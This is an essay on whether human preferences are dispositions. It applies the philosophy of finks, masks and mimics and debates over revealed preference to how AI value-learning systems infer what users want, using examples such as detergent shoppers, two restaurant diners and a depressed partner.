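# Human Preferences as Dispositions in Value Learning

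## Preferences, choices and dispositions

A preference is a person's ranking of one option over another, such as tea over coffee. Some economists have identified this ranking with the pattern of choices a person makes. Others consider it a disposition that a person has even when she has nothing to choose between, and that her choices only sometimes reveal. The disagreement matters for AI systems that try to infer what people want and then act for them, because it affects what such a system should conclude from a choice.

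Suppose a woman buys unscented laundry detergent in a week when the shop has made it cheaper than the scented kind. She may prefer unscented detergent, or she may not care about scent and just want the cheaper bottle. Her purchase doesn't show which. The next week an automated assistant does her shopping, and the scented bottle is now cheaper. The assistant should buy it if she was saving money, but pay extra for the unscented one if she dislikes scent. An assistant that writes her emails would have the same problem. She opened her last email to a client with "Dear Sir", perhaps because she likes formality and perhaps because the client had written that way first, so the assistant can't tell from that email how formally to address the next client, who signs off with a smiley.

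The receipt shows only that she took the unscented bottle at those prices on that day. Anything further is a guess about what she would have done at other prices. Philosophers have written a good deal about how such "would have" claims relate to a thing's standing properties, mostly using glasses and wires as examples, and their vocabulary applies fairly well to preferences.

### The terms

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, in which an agent prefers X to Y. "Subjective" means that the evaluation belongs to someone, and "comparative" separates it from words like "good", which apply to one item at a time. X and Y are easy to misidentify. Whether someone prefers a batch of wood to a crate of bricks depends on whether she wants to heat a room, build a shelter or make a sculpture, so she ranks the results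 directly and the goods only indirectly. The detergent buyer may be ranking something like "clean shirts and no rash". People also have preferences among things they cannot choose between, such as the possible outcomes of a lottery, which is hard to explain if preferences are nothing more than choices.

To have a disposition is to be apt to respond in a certain way in certain circumstances. A glass is fragile even while it sits untouched on a shelf. The stimulus is the circumstance that triggers the disposition, here a blow, and the manifestation is the response, here breaking. Everyday words for dispositions seldom specify either one exactly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) raises the question of whether twisting or shaking should count as a stimulus for fragility, and whether the collapse of a house of cards should count as a manifestation. "Prefers" is at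 least as imprecise. The stimulus might be two bottles on a shelf at equal prices, a question from a friend, or a form with boxes to tick, and a person could respond differently to each.

The causal basis is the underlying property that, together with the stimulus, produces the manifestation. The philosopher David Lewis, in *Finkish Dispositions* (1997), points out that different fragile things may have different causal bases for their fragility. Guala, in *Preferences*, a paper on how economists use the concept, finds the same variety inside a single person. Tony once felt sick after a pepperoni pizza and has refused pepperoni three times since: once from a gut feeling, once because he remembered the food poisoning and thought it over, and once out of habit, without thinking at all. Guala counts this as one preference with three causal bases, and writes the general pattern as

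C [+ causal basis] → B

where C is the trigger and B the behaviour. The brackets mark the part that one can leave out. Somebody ordering for Tony can know that he avoids pepperoni without knowing why. Still, as Guala adds, knowledge of the mechanism usually helps to predict the behaviour across different situations, and it is not hard to see how: an argument about food safety might move Tony while he is deliberating and do nothing to a habit.

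A counterfactual is a statement about what would happen if something were the case that may not be. "If I had struck this match, it would have lit" is the stock example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019). Adding a detail to the "if" part can make a true counterfactual false, which matters a lot for prediction. If I had struck the match in a room without oxygen, it would not have lit. Similarly, "if she had a choice of both bottles, she would take the unscented one" can be true but become false when "and the scented one cost half as much" is added to the "if" part.

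### The simple conditional analysis

In work from the 1920s and 1930s, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rudolf Carnap tried to define dispositions without counterfactuals. He proposed, roughly, that if someone puts a thing into water, it is soluble if and only if it dissolves. This rule doesn't determine whether a lump of sugar that has never been in water is soluble. Carnap accepted this limitation, but most others found it intolerable, because the point of calling sugar soluble is to say something about it while it is dry.

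The simple conditional analysis fills the gap. It holds that a thing is disposed to respond in a certain way to a stimulus exactly when it would respond that way if it received the stimulus. Lewis states it with a time attached, because dispositions come and go, and his version comes out as a formula like this:

x is disposed at time t to give response r to stimulus s ⇔ (x undergoes s at t □→ x gives r)

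The double arrow means "exactly when", and the boxed arrow is Lewis's symbol for the counterfactual, "if it were the case that..., it would be the case that...". Applied to a person instead of sugar, the analysis is that she prefers unscented to scented detergent exactly when she would take the unscented if she had a choice of both. This is attractive because she can have the preference even at midnight when the shops are shut, and anyone can discover it by offering her both bottles and seeing which she takes.

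### Three counterexamples

The analysis fails if a thing can have the disposition while the counterfactual is false, or lack it while the counterfactual is true. Philosophers have described cases of both kinds.

C. B. Martin published the best-known one in 1994, in a passage that Hájek quotes in *Minkish dispositions*. A wire is live if it is disposed to conduct electricity when a conductor touches it. A dead wire is connected to a machine, the electro-fink, which detects any such touch and makes the wire live for as long as the contact lasts. While nothing touches the wire, it is dead and so lacks the disposition. Yet the counterfactual "if a conductor touched the wire, it would conduct" is true. On its reverse cycle, the machine makes a live wire dead the moment a conductor touches it, so the disposition is present but the counterfactual is false. Lewis observes that a sensitive, fast circuit-breaker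 could do the job of the reverse cycle.

The packed glass example comes from Johnston's *How To Speak of The Colors*. A glass cup breaks in stages. A few bonds give way, the cup deforms, and then many bonds go at once. A packing company finds a support that fits inside the cup and stops it deforming. Johnston holds that the packed cup is still fragile even though it would not break if something hit it, so the disposition is present but the counterfactual is false. Unlike the circuit-breaker, the packing leaves the glass unchanged and blocks the process that leads from the blow to the breaking.

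Lewis's third case, which he credits more or less to Daniel Nolan, concerns a styrofoam dish. Styrofoam makes a distinctive sound when something hits it, and the Hater of Styrofoam, who lives within earshot, comes and tears the dish apart when he hears it. If something hit the dish, it would end up broken, so the counterfactual is true. On the reading in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, the dish is plainly not disposed to break. Lewis was more guarded. He allowed that dishes near the Hater are disposed to end up broken, but denied that they are disposed to break by the direct and standard process that fragile things undergo, and said he had no idea whether calling them fragile would be false or merely misleading. Johnston has a cleaner example, since hardly anyone would call a gold chalice fragile because an angel, offended by its garishness, has decided to shatter it if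 anyone drops it.

The electro-fink is a fink, something that removes or creates a disposition at the moment of the test. The packing is a mask, which leaves the disposition in place but blocks its manifestation. The Hater is a mimic, which produces the usual manifestation without the disposition. The table gives the standard verdict on each case and a preference case made to match it.

| Case | Disposition present? | Counterfactual true? | Preference analogue |
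|---|---|---|---|
| Dead wire on the electro-fink | No | Yes | A shopper has never ranked the two detergents. A survey asks which she prefers, and she forms a view on the spot and ticks "unscented". |
| Live wire, reverse cycle | Yes | No | A teenager prefers the blue jacket until his mother offers to buy it, and at that moment he goes off it. |
| Glass in packing | Yes | No | A shopper abroad prefers unscented detergent but cannot read the labels. She takes a scented bottle because it looks like her usual brand. |
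| Styrofoam dish near the Hater | No (Lewis hedges) | Yes | A shopper does not care about scent. Whenever she asks for detergent, a clerk who hates perfume puts the unscented bottle in her bag. |

An assistant that relied on the simple analysis would credit the survey-taker with an earlier preference she never had, and the clerk's customer with one she still doesn't have. It would also miss what the teenager wanted a minute ago and what the shopper abroad wants now. Translating the labels would solve the problem for the shopper, who would then reach for the unscented bottle, but making the offer more clearly would not reveal the teenager's old preference.

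Choices still provide some evidence of preferences. Lewis thought Martin had decisively refuted the analysis, and he built a more complicated one, but he accepted the original as a rough generalization because fragile things usually break when struck. How well the generalization holds for preferences is an empirical question, and there is no reason to expect the same answer for choosing detergent as for choosing a career.

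These verdicts have critics. Hájek agrees that the wire on the reverse cycle is live, but he denies that it is disposed to conduct when touched, because the machine would prevent it from conducting. He and Lewis disagree about whether a thing's dispositions depend partly on its surroundings. Lewis thinks they do not. He imagines a sorcerer who watches over one fragile glass, ready to toughen it with a spell if anything strikes it. The glass is an exact duplicate of others from the same production line, and Lewis holds that duplicates under the same laws of nature must have the same dispositions. Hájek replies that the match in his kitchen is disposed to light, but an exact duplicate in a vacuum is not.

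Hájek's position, applied to the shopper abroad, would be that she prefers unscented detergent but is not disposed to take it from that shelf. This seems sensible, since her disposition predicts what she will buy there, and an assistant can use her preference to decide what to buy for her. But Hájek's objection does not rescue the simple analysis as an account of preference, because he concedes that the counterfactual fails to capture ordinary words such as "live" and "fragile", and "prefers" is an ordinary word.

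### Value learning

Value learning means having an AI system infer what people want from evidence, so that it can act on it. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual methods. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function (a rule that assigns a number to each action in each situation) that would make sense of people's behaviour. Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses people's judgements of which of two outputs is better. Recommender systems rely on what users click and watch, and some methods also use what people say. All of these normally produce a reward function or a utility function (a score for whole outcomes) that ranks the options. Because people make mistakes, most of these methods assume that choice is noisy. The common assumption, Boltzmann rationality, is that the probability of a choice c is proportional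 to exp(β·E[U(c)]), where E[U(c)] is the expected utility of c and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. With two options one unit of utility apart, the person picks the better one 50 per cent of the time if β is 0, about 73 per cent if β is 1, and about 95 per cent if β is 3.

A system of this kind has to generalize to situations nobody has observed, or it would be useless the first time prices changed. A record of past choices isn't enough for that. Suppose someone buys ten apples and then two oranges. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that a utility function on which she likes apples better explains the purchases, but so does a degenerate one that gives a score of one to exactly that sequence of purchases. Only the first helps predict what she will buy on her next trip. Storing a long list of her comparisons is little better, since it gives almost no guidance on choices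 that aren't on the list. So the designers must build in assumptions about how choices come from preferences, such as the noise in the Boltzmann formula. That assumption suits a shopper who occasionally grabs the wrong bottle. But the shopper abroad takes the wrong bottle every week for the same reason, and with any β above zero the formula will count each purchase as further evidence that she likes scent.

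## Preference and choice in economics: two diners at one restaurant

The shopper abroad took the wrong bottle because she was mistaken about what was in it, but an observer can misread a choice even when the chooser has made no mistake. In a case from Guala, Tony prefers Pizza Vesuvio to Pizza Bella Napoli, but he believes that Vesuvio is closed tonight, so he eats at Bella Napoli. Vincent prefers Bella Napoli, believes that both are open, and eats there too. Their bills could be identical, so a booking assistant that learned only from the bills would send both men back to Bella Napoli next week, even if Vesuvio were open and Tony would rather eat there.

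An observer can infer Vincent's preference from the bill only if they know he thought both places were open. Tony thought Vesuvio was closed, so the same bill shows at most that he would rather eat at Bella Napoli than go without pizza. Trying to infer the beliefs from behaviour first raises a similar problem. Walking past Vesuvio suggests that Tony thinks it is closed only if he would otherwise have gone in, and Vincent would have walked past anyway. The observer therefore needs to know each man's preference to infer his belief, and vice versa. Guala sees no satisfactory way out of this circle using behaviour alone.

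Beliefs also come in degrees. Suppose that dinner at Vesuvio is worth 10 to Tony, dinner at Bella Napoli 8, and a walk to a closed restaurant 0. If he thinks Vesuvio is open with probability p, going there is worth 10p to him, so he picks Bella Napoli whenever p is below 0.8. If dinner at Vesuvio is worth only 6 to Vincent, and dinner at Bella Napoli is worth 8 to him too, he picks Bella Napoli whatever p is. Someone who sees a man go to Bella Napoli learns only that p × u(Vesuvio) is no greater than u(Bella Napoli), where u is the worth of each dinner to him. Either a low p or a low opinion of Vesuvio could explain his choice.

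Guala thinks the problem is widespread, and he gives another example. Tony and Vincent both decline to give money for the neighbourhood Christmas fair. Tony believes nobody else will give, and he is sorry the fair won't happen. Vincent hates Christmas fairs and wouldn't give even if everyone else did. An organiser who showed Tony twenty pledges might well persuade him to give, but the same list wouldn't change Vincent's mind. She can't tell from their refusals which man to approach, but she could if she knew about Tony's regret.

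### Samuelson's programme

Economists wanted to work from choices alone because early theories of demand explained what people bought by the pleasure, or utility, they got from it, which nobody could measure. Later theories replaced pleasure with a ranking of options, and in 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed to do without the ranking as well, "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis", as Guala quotes him. Samuelson started from choices and required only that they be consistent, meaning that a consumer who picks one bundle of goods over another doesn't also pick the second over the first. This condition is now known as the weak axiom of revealed preference.

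Vredenburgh (2023), in *Causal Explanation and Revealed Preferences*, states the axiom in terms of prices. Write p·B for the cost of bundle B at prices p. Then the axiom is:

if a consumer buys B at prices p when p·C ≤ p·B, then whenever she buys C at prices q, q·B > q·C

Under the axiom, if she once bought B when she could have afforded C, she buys C only when she can't afford B. Suppose that a pizza costs 4 and a beer 2, and she buys three pizzas and two beers for 16 when she could have had two pizzas and three beers for 14. Next month a pizza costs 2 and a beer 4. She breaks the axiom if she now buys two pizzas and three beers for 16, because three pizzas and two beers would have cost 14. An economist can establish this from two receipts and a price list, without asking her anything.

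Samuelson showed that much of the standard theory of consumer demand needs only this restriction. But he was working on choice without risk, where consumers know exactly what they are buying. Tony and Vincent pose a problem because that assumption doesn't hold in their case. An economist can include their beliefs among the circumstances in which each man chose, and Guala thinks this is scientifically right, but it brings back the psychology that the programme was supposed to remove.

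Economists have read the programme in a strong and a weak way. On the strong reading, preferences are patterns in choice, and "Vincent prefers Bella Napoli" is shorthand for what he does. On the weak reading, preferences are something else, and choices are evidence of them. Samuelson's own view is in dispute. Guala notes that recent historians doubt he was ever a committed behaviourist, and that the phrase "revealed preference" appears only in his work of 1948. The phrase suits the weak reading better, since a thing has to be distinct from whatever reveals it. The example of the two diners refutes the strong reading in its simplest form, because the men make the same choice but have different preferences. The example is consistent with the weak reading, which leaves open what the choices are evidence of.

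### What choices are evidence of

The philosopher Daniel Hausman holds that a preference is a total subjective comparative evaluation. As Thoma (2021) describes his view in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, someone prefers one option to another if she judges it better after considering everything relevant. The word "total" departs from ordinary speech, in which Tony might prefer Vesuvio and still go to Bella Napoli because his aunt owns it. On Hausman's usage, Tony prefers Bella Napoli, because his ranking already includes his sense of duty to his aunt. His beliefs and practical limits are not part of the ranking, but they combine with it to determine what he does.

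The best argument for a view of this kind is that people need to rank things they will never choose between. Suppose Tony drives and decides which part of town to go to, and Vincent picks the restaurant when they arrive. To decide where to drive, Tony has to rank the restaurants Vincent might pick, even though Tony won't choose among them. Game theory is largely about situations like this. A drawback of the view is that having a complete and consistent ranking of everything would be, in Hausman's words, a "remarkable intellectual achievement", so the economist's model of a person is at best an idealisation of the rankings real people have.

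Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, defend mentalism, a broader position on which preferences and beliefs are real states of mind and not just redescriptions of behaviour. Their main target is a 2008 paper by Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, who argued that choices are the only proper evidence for an economic theory and that a theory has no content beyond the choices it implies. Dietrich and List reply that the second claim doesn't follow from the first. Archaeologists, for example, have only pots and pans as evidence, but their theories are about how people lived. Physicists accept that electrons exist on the evidence of trails in a cloud chamber. Dietrich and List also reject the first claim, because scientists keep finding new kinds of evidence, and they see no reason for economists to exclude what people say or what physiologists measure.

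This is a good reply to anyone who doubts preferences because nobody can see them. It doesn't show that every number in a model of a person corresponds to something in her mind, and Dietrich and List give an example of a number that may not. If a utility function fits someone's choices between gambles, so does any function made by multiplying all its values by the same positive number and adding a constant. Tony's utilities of 10, 8 and 0 could just as well be 23, 19 and 3, and he would still switch restaurants at a probability of 0.8. Most economists would say there is no fact about which set is correct.

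Guala agrees that preferences are real and explain behaviour, but denies that they have to be mental. He takes them to be belief-dependent dispositions, meaning that a person's beliefs are among the circumstances that trigger them. Their causal basis can vary, as it did when Tony kept refusing pepperoni. Hausman's account best fits the one refusal that Tony thought over.

The basis need not lie in one person's head either. Guala describes a hiring committee whose three members rank the candidates as follows:

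| Member | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Smith | Jones | Brown |
| 2 | Brown | Smith | Jones |
| 3 | Jones | Brown | Smith |

The committee's rules require it to vote on two candidates at a time. Smith beats Jones by two votes to one, Jones beats Brown by two to one, and Brown beats Smith by two to one, so the committee's preferences are circular even though each member's are consistent. A single car buyer can also have circular preferences. If she compares three cars two at a time on comfort, speed and price, and always takes the car that wins on two of the three, she may prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Her circular preferences come from a mental shortcut, and she might avoid them if somebody presented the cars differently. Presenting the candidates differently would not help the committee, which needs a new voting rule. Biologists also apply choice theory to hermit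 crabs, which are slower to abandon a good shell than a poor one when they get electric shocks, but it would be odd to say that a crab makes a total evaluation of its shells.

A mentalist can answer that any state that plays the right part in producing behaviour is mental, whatever it is made of, so committees and crabs can have mental states too. Guala thinks this makes the word "mental" too broad without providing a science that covers all the cases. The dispute matters less for an assistant that works for one person, because both sides expect her preferences to have a psychological basis and accept that beliefs affect how preferences lead to choices. It would matter more for a system that served a family or a company, because the members' own rankings might not reveal what the group is disposed to choose.

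### Choices nobody has made

Recent defenders of revealed preference appeal to what people would choose, which is a disposition, rather than to a record of what they have chosen. This version of the strong reading is better than the one the diners refute because it can handle choices a person has never faced. Tony, for example, has never had to choose between Vesuvio and a pizzeria that opened yesterday in another city. If "prefers" meant "has chosen", he would have no preference between them. If it meant "has never chosen the other when this one was available", he would prefer each of them to the other.

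In *Preferences and Positivist Methodology in Economics*, Clarke says that an agent, Eve, weakly "T-prefers" lobster to steak if and only if there is some circumstance in which she would choose guaranteed lobster with guaranteed steak also on the menu. ("Weakly" leaves room for indifference.) He claims that when economists write preferences into a model, they are using a shorthand for facts about T-preference, much as a blue line on a transport map is shorthand for a motorway. He doesn't claim that this is what ordinary people mean by preferring.

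This version avoids an objection that critics often make, that revealed preference theory cuts economics off from psychology. Clarke imagines researchers who offer people different mixtures of Coke and Pepsi for a year and find that each person picks the mixture with the higher value of

a·ln(x) + (1 − a)·ln(y)

where x is the number of cans of Coke, y the number of cans of Pepsi, and a a number that differs from person to person. For Conor a is 2/3 and for Rose it is 1/4. Offered four Cokes and one Pepsi or one Coke and eight Pepsis, Conor takes the first and Rose the second. The researchers then discover that the skin's electrical response while someone drinks a Coke predicts a very well, which saves them a year per person. Their model is only about choices, but they can test it with physiological evidence.

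Clarke's definition depends on ordinary preferences more than it appears to. He excludes circumstances that are too far-fetched, and counts a circumstance as acceptable if the agent's ordinary preferences in it are the same as her actual ones. This handles finks well, such as the offer that puts the teenager off his jacket, but nobody can apply the definition without already having the ordinary notion of preference. Clarke admits that he isn't offering a reduction. He also sets aside the problem of belief, and the word "guaranteed" in his definition would help with Tony only if Tony believed the guarantee.

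Another of Clarke's examples is more worrying for value learning. Adam compulsively buys kitchenware that he has no use for and takes no pleasure in, even though he would rather rent films. An economist can predict his spending quite accurately with a model that overstates how much he likes kitchenware. Clarke advises accepting the model for describing how prices and taxes affect what Adam buys, but rejecting it for describing his psychology. That seems right, but an assistant that shops for Adam has to do more than predict his purchases, because if it used the economist's model, it would order him kitchenware he has no use for.

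Vredenburgh answers a different objection. Critics argue that if a preference is a pattern of choice, it can't explain choices, because "he chose it because he preferred it" would mean "he chose it because he chose it". She replies with Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which two groups live on a grid and everyone follows the same rule. They stay put if at least a certain share of their neighbours belong to their own group, and otherwise move to the nearest empty cell that meets this condition. When the groups are about equal in size, a random pattern emerges if the share is below one third, and the groups separate if it is above. The rule is a disposition, and changing it changes the outcome, regardless of whether people follow it out of racism or because they want a mixed neighbourhood in which they aren't badly outnumbered.

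If explaining something causally means showing what it depends on, this is a causal explanation, and I see no reason to deny that it is often the right one for a city. One can still object that the residents must have beliefs about who their neighbours are, or that a disposition with so many possible bases is itself a loosely specified mental state. But Vredenburgh herself accepts that when one person chooses a particular option, as the user of a personal assistant does, facts about that person's mind often explain more and also extend to new options.

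### How finely to describe the options

Thoma begins her defence with an example from her own breakfast. One morning she drinks coffee because she prefers the taste, and the next she drinks tea because she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm. Her flatmate tries to write down her preferences. If the options are "coffee" and "tea", she strictly preferred coffee on the first day and tea on the second, and no single ranking fits both days. He can't call her indifferent, because on either day she would have gone to some trouble to find her chosen drink if he had misplaced it. So he has to describe the options in more detail, such as "coffee with no meeting ahead" and "tea with a meeting ahead". To cover other mornings, he would have to add how good the coffee is, whether the milk is running out, and whether a tea drinker she wants to impress is present.

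Thoma argues that everyday desires are coarser than the preferences in decision theory. People want coffee, or want to be calm. They seldom have an attitude to the specific combination of coffee, plenty of milk and no meeting, and choosing consistently is no reason to think they do. She concludes that the detailed preferences in decision theory are best understood as descriptions of choice. The coarser desires, which do explain what people do, have to be inferred from the pattern of their choices.

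Her point about everyday desires is persuasive, but mentalists can answer the conclusion. A preference could be the whole mechanism that leads to coffee on most days and would lead to tea if a meeting came up. It needn't be a thought that passes through her mind at the kettle. If the flatmate had watched only on days without meetings, a function that always ranks coffee above tea would fit every choice he saw and still be wrong about her.

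Thoma allows the description of an option to include the chooser's beliefs. In the restaurant case, Tony chose Bella Napoli believing Vesuvio was shut, and Vincent chose it believing Vesuvio was open. These now count as different choices, so the men's preferences can differ too. But an observer can no longer tell what either man chose just by watching him enter the restaurant. The observer must also decide which beliefs to include. Thoma wants every feature that could affect the person's choices in the situations of interest. Tony presumably has beliefs about the colour of the awning too, and the observer may leave these out only if Tony doesn't care about awnings. Finding out which features affect his choices seems very similar to finding out what he cares about.

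The blog post *Objects of revealed preference* shows how many preferences could explain a single choice. If you take an apple and leave a banana, you may prefer apples, but you may also want to leave the banana for someone else, like to take whatever is on the left, or prefer apples on Monday afternoons in Paris. If the description of each option includes everything you might care about, no option ever appears twice, so Monday's choice can't be used to predict Tuesday's. Even ten yes-or-no features would give 1,024 situations in which to compare an apple with a banana. Economists usually avoid this problem by assuming that people care only about the goods they get. This assumption makes the utility function easy to find, but the function will be wrong for anyone who left the banana out of politeness.

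The post also doubts that a description consistent with the person's beliefs is enough. Suppose you know that one cup holds water and the other petrol, but you are wrong about which is which, and you pick up the petrol. You believed your options were "taking a cup of petrol" and "taking a cup of water", but it would be absurd to conclude that you prefer petrol. Belief also comes in degrees, since you might only suspect that the apple is made of wax. The post suggests describing the act in a way that fits every possibility you have in mind, such as "taking the thing that looks like an apple", and then asking what it would lead to in each. Tony's options become walking to one door or the other, with a dinner or a locked door at the end. The calculation with p worked this way, and it seems to be the right form for a learner to use. Someone still has to decide which outcomes to tell apart, and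 the post offers no good solution to that.

So a disposition to choose doesn't determine a utility function until somebody has decided how to describe the options. In practice, a system's designers do this when they choose what to record. If the booking assistant stores only the restaurant and the price, it can't learn that Tony avoids Bella Napoli when his former boss is there, however many dinners it records.

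### Which dispositions count

All these defences of revealed preference concern dispositions to choose. In *A Dispositionalist Approach to Desire and Valuing*, Schwitzgebel (2024) thinks this is too narrow, because wanting something also involves dispositions to feel and to think. If he wants his daughter to do well in school, he tends to encourage her, avoid interrupting her homework, feel pleased when she succeeds and anxious when she isn't working, and plan accordingly. Having the desire is just matching this profile closely enough when other things are equal, so he can still have it if he doesn't encourage homework while the house is on fire. The underlying mechanism matters only because it supports the profile, so an alien with a quite different brain could have the same desire.

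On this view, Tony's regret about the fair is part of his wanting the fair. The same goes for checking Vesuvio's opening hours in the afternoon, or cheering up when someone tells him that it is open after all. With his permission, a learner could use any of this evidence, which would often distinguish him from Vincent faster than another month of bills. Dietrich and List would allow the same evidence, and so would Clarke, as the Coke experiment shows. But Clarke and Schwitzgebel would disagree about Adam, who takes no pleasure in saucepans. For Clarke's economist, that matters only if it helps predict what Adam buys, while Schwitzgebel would count it against his wanting saucepans even if he kept buying them forever.

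Schwitzgebel also allows that someone can be in between wanting a thing and not wanting it. A dieter may have some dispositions that fit wanting a slice of cake and others that don't, and there may be no further fact about what he really wants. The usual models can't represent this. Under the Boltzmann formula from the previous section, a person who takes each of two options half the time either values them equally or is choosing at random. Someone who is torn may behave the same way, but she longs for whichever option she didn't take. An assistant that flipped a coin for her would be treating her conflict as indifference. It would do better to record which of her dispositions favor each option, and perhaps to ask her.

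The main rival to this view holds that a preference is a mental state that underlies the dispositions. Jahn and Beck (2023), in *Do you believe in Deep Down?*, describe both positions as accounts of valuing, which Schwitzgebel regards as much the same kind of thing as desiring. On the "surface-account", to value something is to have enough of the characteristic dispositions to act, feel and deliberate. On the "layer-account", it is to have a mental state that represents the thing as valuable. That state normally causes the dispositions, so they are evidence of valuing but not part of it.

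Jahn and Beck test the two accounts on Barak, who becomes severely depressed after years as a devoted partner to Abby. He stops trying to resolve their quarrels, hardly reacts to her good or bad news, and forgets what she needs. When asked, he sincerely says that he values the relationship. On the surface-account, he no longer does, because he has lost almost all the dispositions. On the layer-account, he may well still value it, and his sincere answer is good evidence that the underlying state has survived. Mixed cases don't decide between the accounts, since a defender of underlying states can explain them by two conflicting representations, one guiding what a person says and the other what she does. Jahn and Beck leave the question open. They suspect the answer depends on whether people want the concept to explain behaviour in depth or to know how someone will act when it matters.

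An assistant that manages Barak's calendar needs some answer, because his anniversary is coming up and he hasn't mentioned it. If a drug would lift his depression and bring all his old habits back, the surface-account can still say that he had the dispositions throughout and that the depression masked them. Jahn and Beck block this reply by adopting the simple conditional analysis, to which the packed glass was a counterexample. They add that Barak might be worn down rather than ill, with no drug that would restore him. Then his sincere answer would be nearly the only evidence that he values the relationship, against months of contrary conduct. The assistant could still keep the evening free, since that would barely inconvenience him, but it would have much weaker grounds for turning down a job abroad on his behalf.

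## The protected glass and a questionnaire-based ethical profile

Jahn and Beck could deny that Barak still had his old dispositions because they accepted the simple conditional analysis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists eight more sophisticated analyses. Each implies something different about which choices count as evidence of a disposition, and so about what a value-learning system should store.

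Lewis's sorcerer, who would cast a spell to toughen his fragile glass if anything hit it, is a good test for analyses of dispositions. The spell needn't be instantaneous, because cracks take time to spread. In *Lewis' conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised*, Schlosser describes a variation in which the sorcerer leaves the glass unchanged but covers it with a protective coating at the moment of the blow. He also discusses a sorcerer who watches over a sturdy concrete block and, whenever somebody drops it, turns the floor to diamond and raises the floor so fast that the block breaks. The toughening spell is a fink, the coating is a mask, and the diamond floor is a mimic. Most people would call the glass fragile in both cases and would not call the block fragile, so an analysis should agree with them or explain why they are wrong.

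### Lewis's reformed analysis

Lewis's own replacement, in *Finkish Dispositions*, comes to this when simplified:

x is disposed to give response r to stimulus s ⇔ x has an intrinsic property B such that, if x underwent s and kept B for long enough, s and B would together cause x to give r

An intrinsic property is one that a thing has regardless of its surroundings. For the glass, B is presumably its molecular structure. If something hit the glass and the structure stayed as it was, the glass would break, so it is fragile even though the spell would in fact change the structure. "If something hit it, it would lose B" and "if something hit it and it kept B, it would break" can both be true, because the second describes a more far-fetched situation. Lewis also requires B to be all of the glass's own contribution to the breaking. Otherwise a glass with only half of what makes things fragile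 would already count as fragile if a blow would supply the other half.

One can't simply suppose that the glass keeps all its intrinsic properties when something hits it. Lewis points out that such a glass couldn't bend or vibrate, so it wouldn't break. The same problem arises with people. To ask whether the teenager wanted the blue jacket, one supposes that his mother offers to buy it and that his liking for it survives the offer. Other things about him have to change, or he wouldn't hear her. An observer therefore has to know which part of him is the liking, and observers seldom know that.

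Lewis requires B to be an intrinsic property because of cases like that of Willie, a weakling and a pacifist with a very big brother. Anyone who bothers Willie gets hurt, but Lewis thinks the disposition to hurt them belongs to the brother.

The reformed analysis handles the toughening spell, but not the other two cases. The coated glass keeps its structure and still wouldn't break. The concrete block also keeps its structure, but it would break when the diamond floor hit it. Lewis treats cases like these as problems about how to specify the stimulus and the response. A poison, for example, is better defined as something that kills people who swallow it without the antidote. The block, like the styrofoam dish, wouldn't break by the standard process that "fragile" seems to require. Other words, such as "lethal", are less strict, and people call HIV a lethal virus even though it kills by weakening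 the body's defences against other infections.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Lewis apparently can't give this answer about masks if he keeps his argument against the simple analysis. He argued that the sorcerer's glass must have the same dispositions as its duplicates. But if a packed glass is disposed to break only when something hits it without the packing, it lacks a disposition that its unpacked duplicate has, which is simply to break when hit. Hájek adds that whether a counterfactual is true usually depends on a thing's surroundings, and that this is true of the counterfactual in Lewis's own analysis.

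Schlosser tries to repair the analysis by replacing the requirement that the glass keep B with an independence condition. He assumes that the blow affects the glass's structure only in the course of breaking it, which rules out the toughening spell. To handle masks, he also assumes that the blow and the breaking are connected only through the glass's own structure. This matches what people assume about ordinary glasses. It would be harder to apply to a shopper, because an observer would have to know which effects of an offer work through her preference and which bypass it.

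### Putting the exceptions into the stimulus

Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen defend the simple analysis by changing the verdicts about which dispositions things have. As the Stanford Encyclopedia presents their view, the protected glass is disposed to break when hit without interference, which is why people call it fragile, but it is not disposed to break when hit. A styrofoam dish near the Hater is disposed to break when hit, but not when hit without interference. In each case the disposition and the matching counterfactual are true or false together. This approach treats finks, masks and mimics in the same way, whereas Lewis needs a separate device for each, but it makes a thing's dispositions depend on its surroundings.

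Hájek agrees with Choi that the sorcerer's glass isn't disposed to break when something hits it, but he thinks the simple analysis fails for ordinary glasses. One glass might have a 90 per cent chance of breaking wherever something hits it, while another always breaks unless something hits a strong spot covering a tenth of its surface. Both are fragile, but it isn't true of either that it would break if something hit it, because it might not. Adding "probably" to the analysis would help with the first glass but not the second, since a blow to the strong spot would almost certainly leave it whole. Lewis's analysis has the same problem, because if a glass might survive a blow, it isn't true that the blow and the glass's structure would cause it to break.

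The phrase "nothing interferes" is also a problem. If interference is whatever stops the glass from breaking, the analysis reduces to the claim that the glass would break unless it didn't. The alternative is to describe the right conditions positively. Manley and Wasserman (2008), in *On linking dispositions and conditionals*, call this "getting specific" and reject it. One of their examples is a drop on Earth from exactly one metre, through air, onto a surface of a stated hardness.

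Their main objection is that sturdy things can have an Achilles' heel. A concrete block might survive every ordinary fall but have one corner that sets off a chain reaction if it lands there at exactly the right angle and force. If the stimulus describes that fall, the block counts as fragile. A delicate crystal glass might also survive one particular fall, but it would be odd to call it sturdy for that reason. So an object that breaks in one exact situation isn't necessarily fragile, and a fragile object doesn't have to break in every situation.

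### Counting cases

Manley and Wasserman conclude that fragility is a matter of how many situations a thing would break in. On their view:

x is disposed to give r to s ⇔ x would give r in a suitable proportion of s-cases

An s-case is a fully specific situation in which s happens. The crystal glass breaks in most falls and the concrete block in very few. The view also explains how one glass can be more fragile than another. A single counterfactual can't explain this, because it is either true or false. The suitable proportion needn't be more than half. Hájek suggests that rattlesnakes are disposed to attack when people provoke them even if they usually don't, at least when compared with more docile snakes.

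In *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?*, Vetter supports the idea but finds a gap in it. If a plate has a 99 per cent chance of breaking in every fall, and each case is a type of fall, then the plate would not definitely break in any case, so it scores zero. She recommends specifying each case's whole history, including what happened to the plate, so that it breaks in about 99 per cent of cases.

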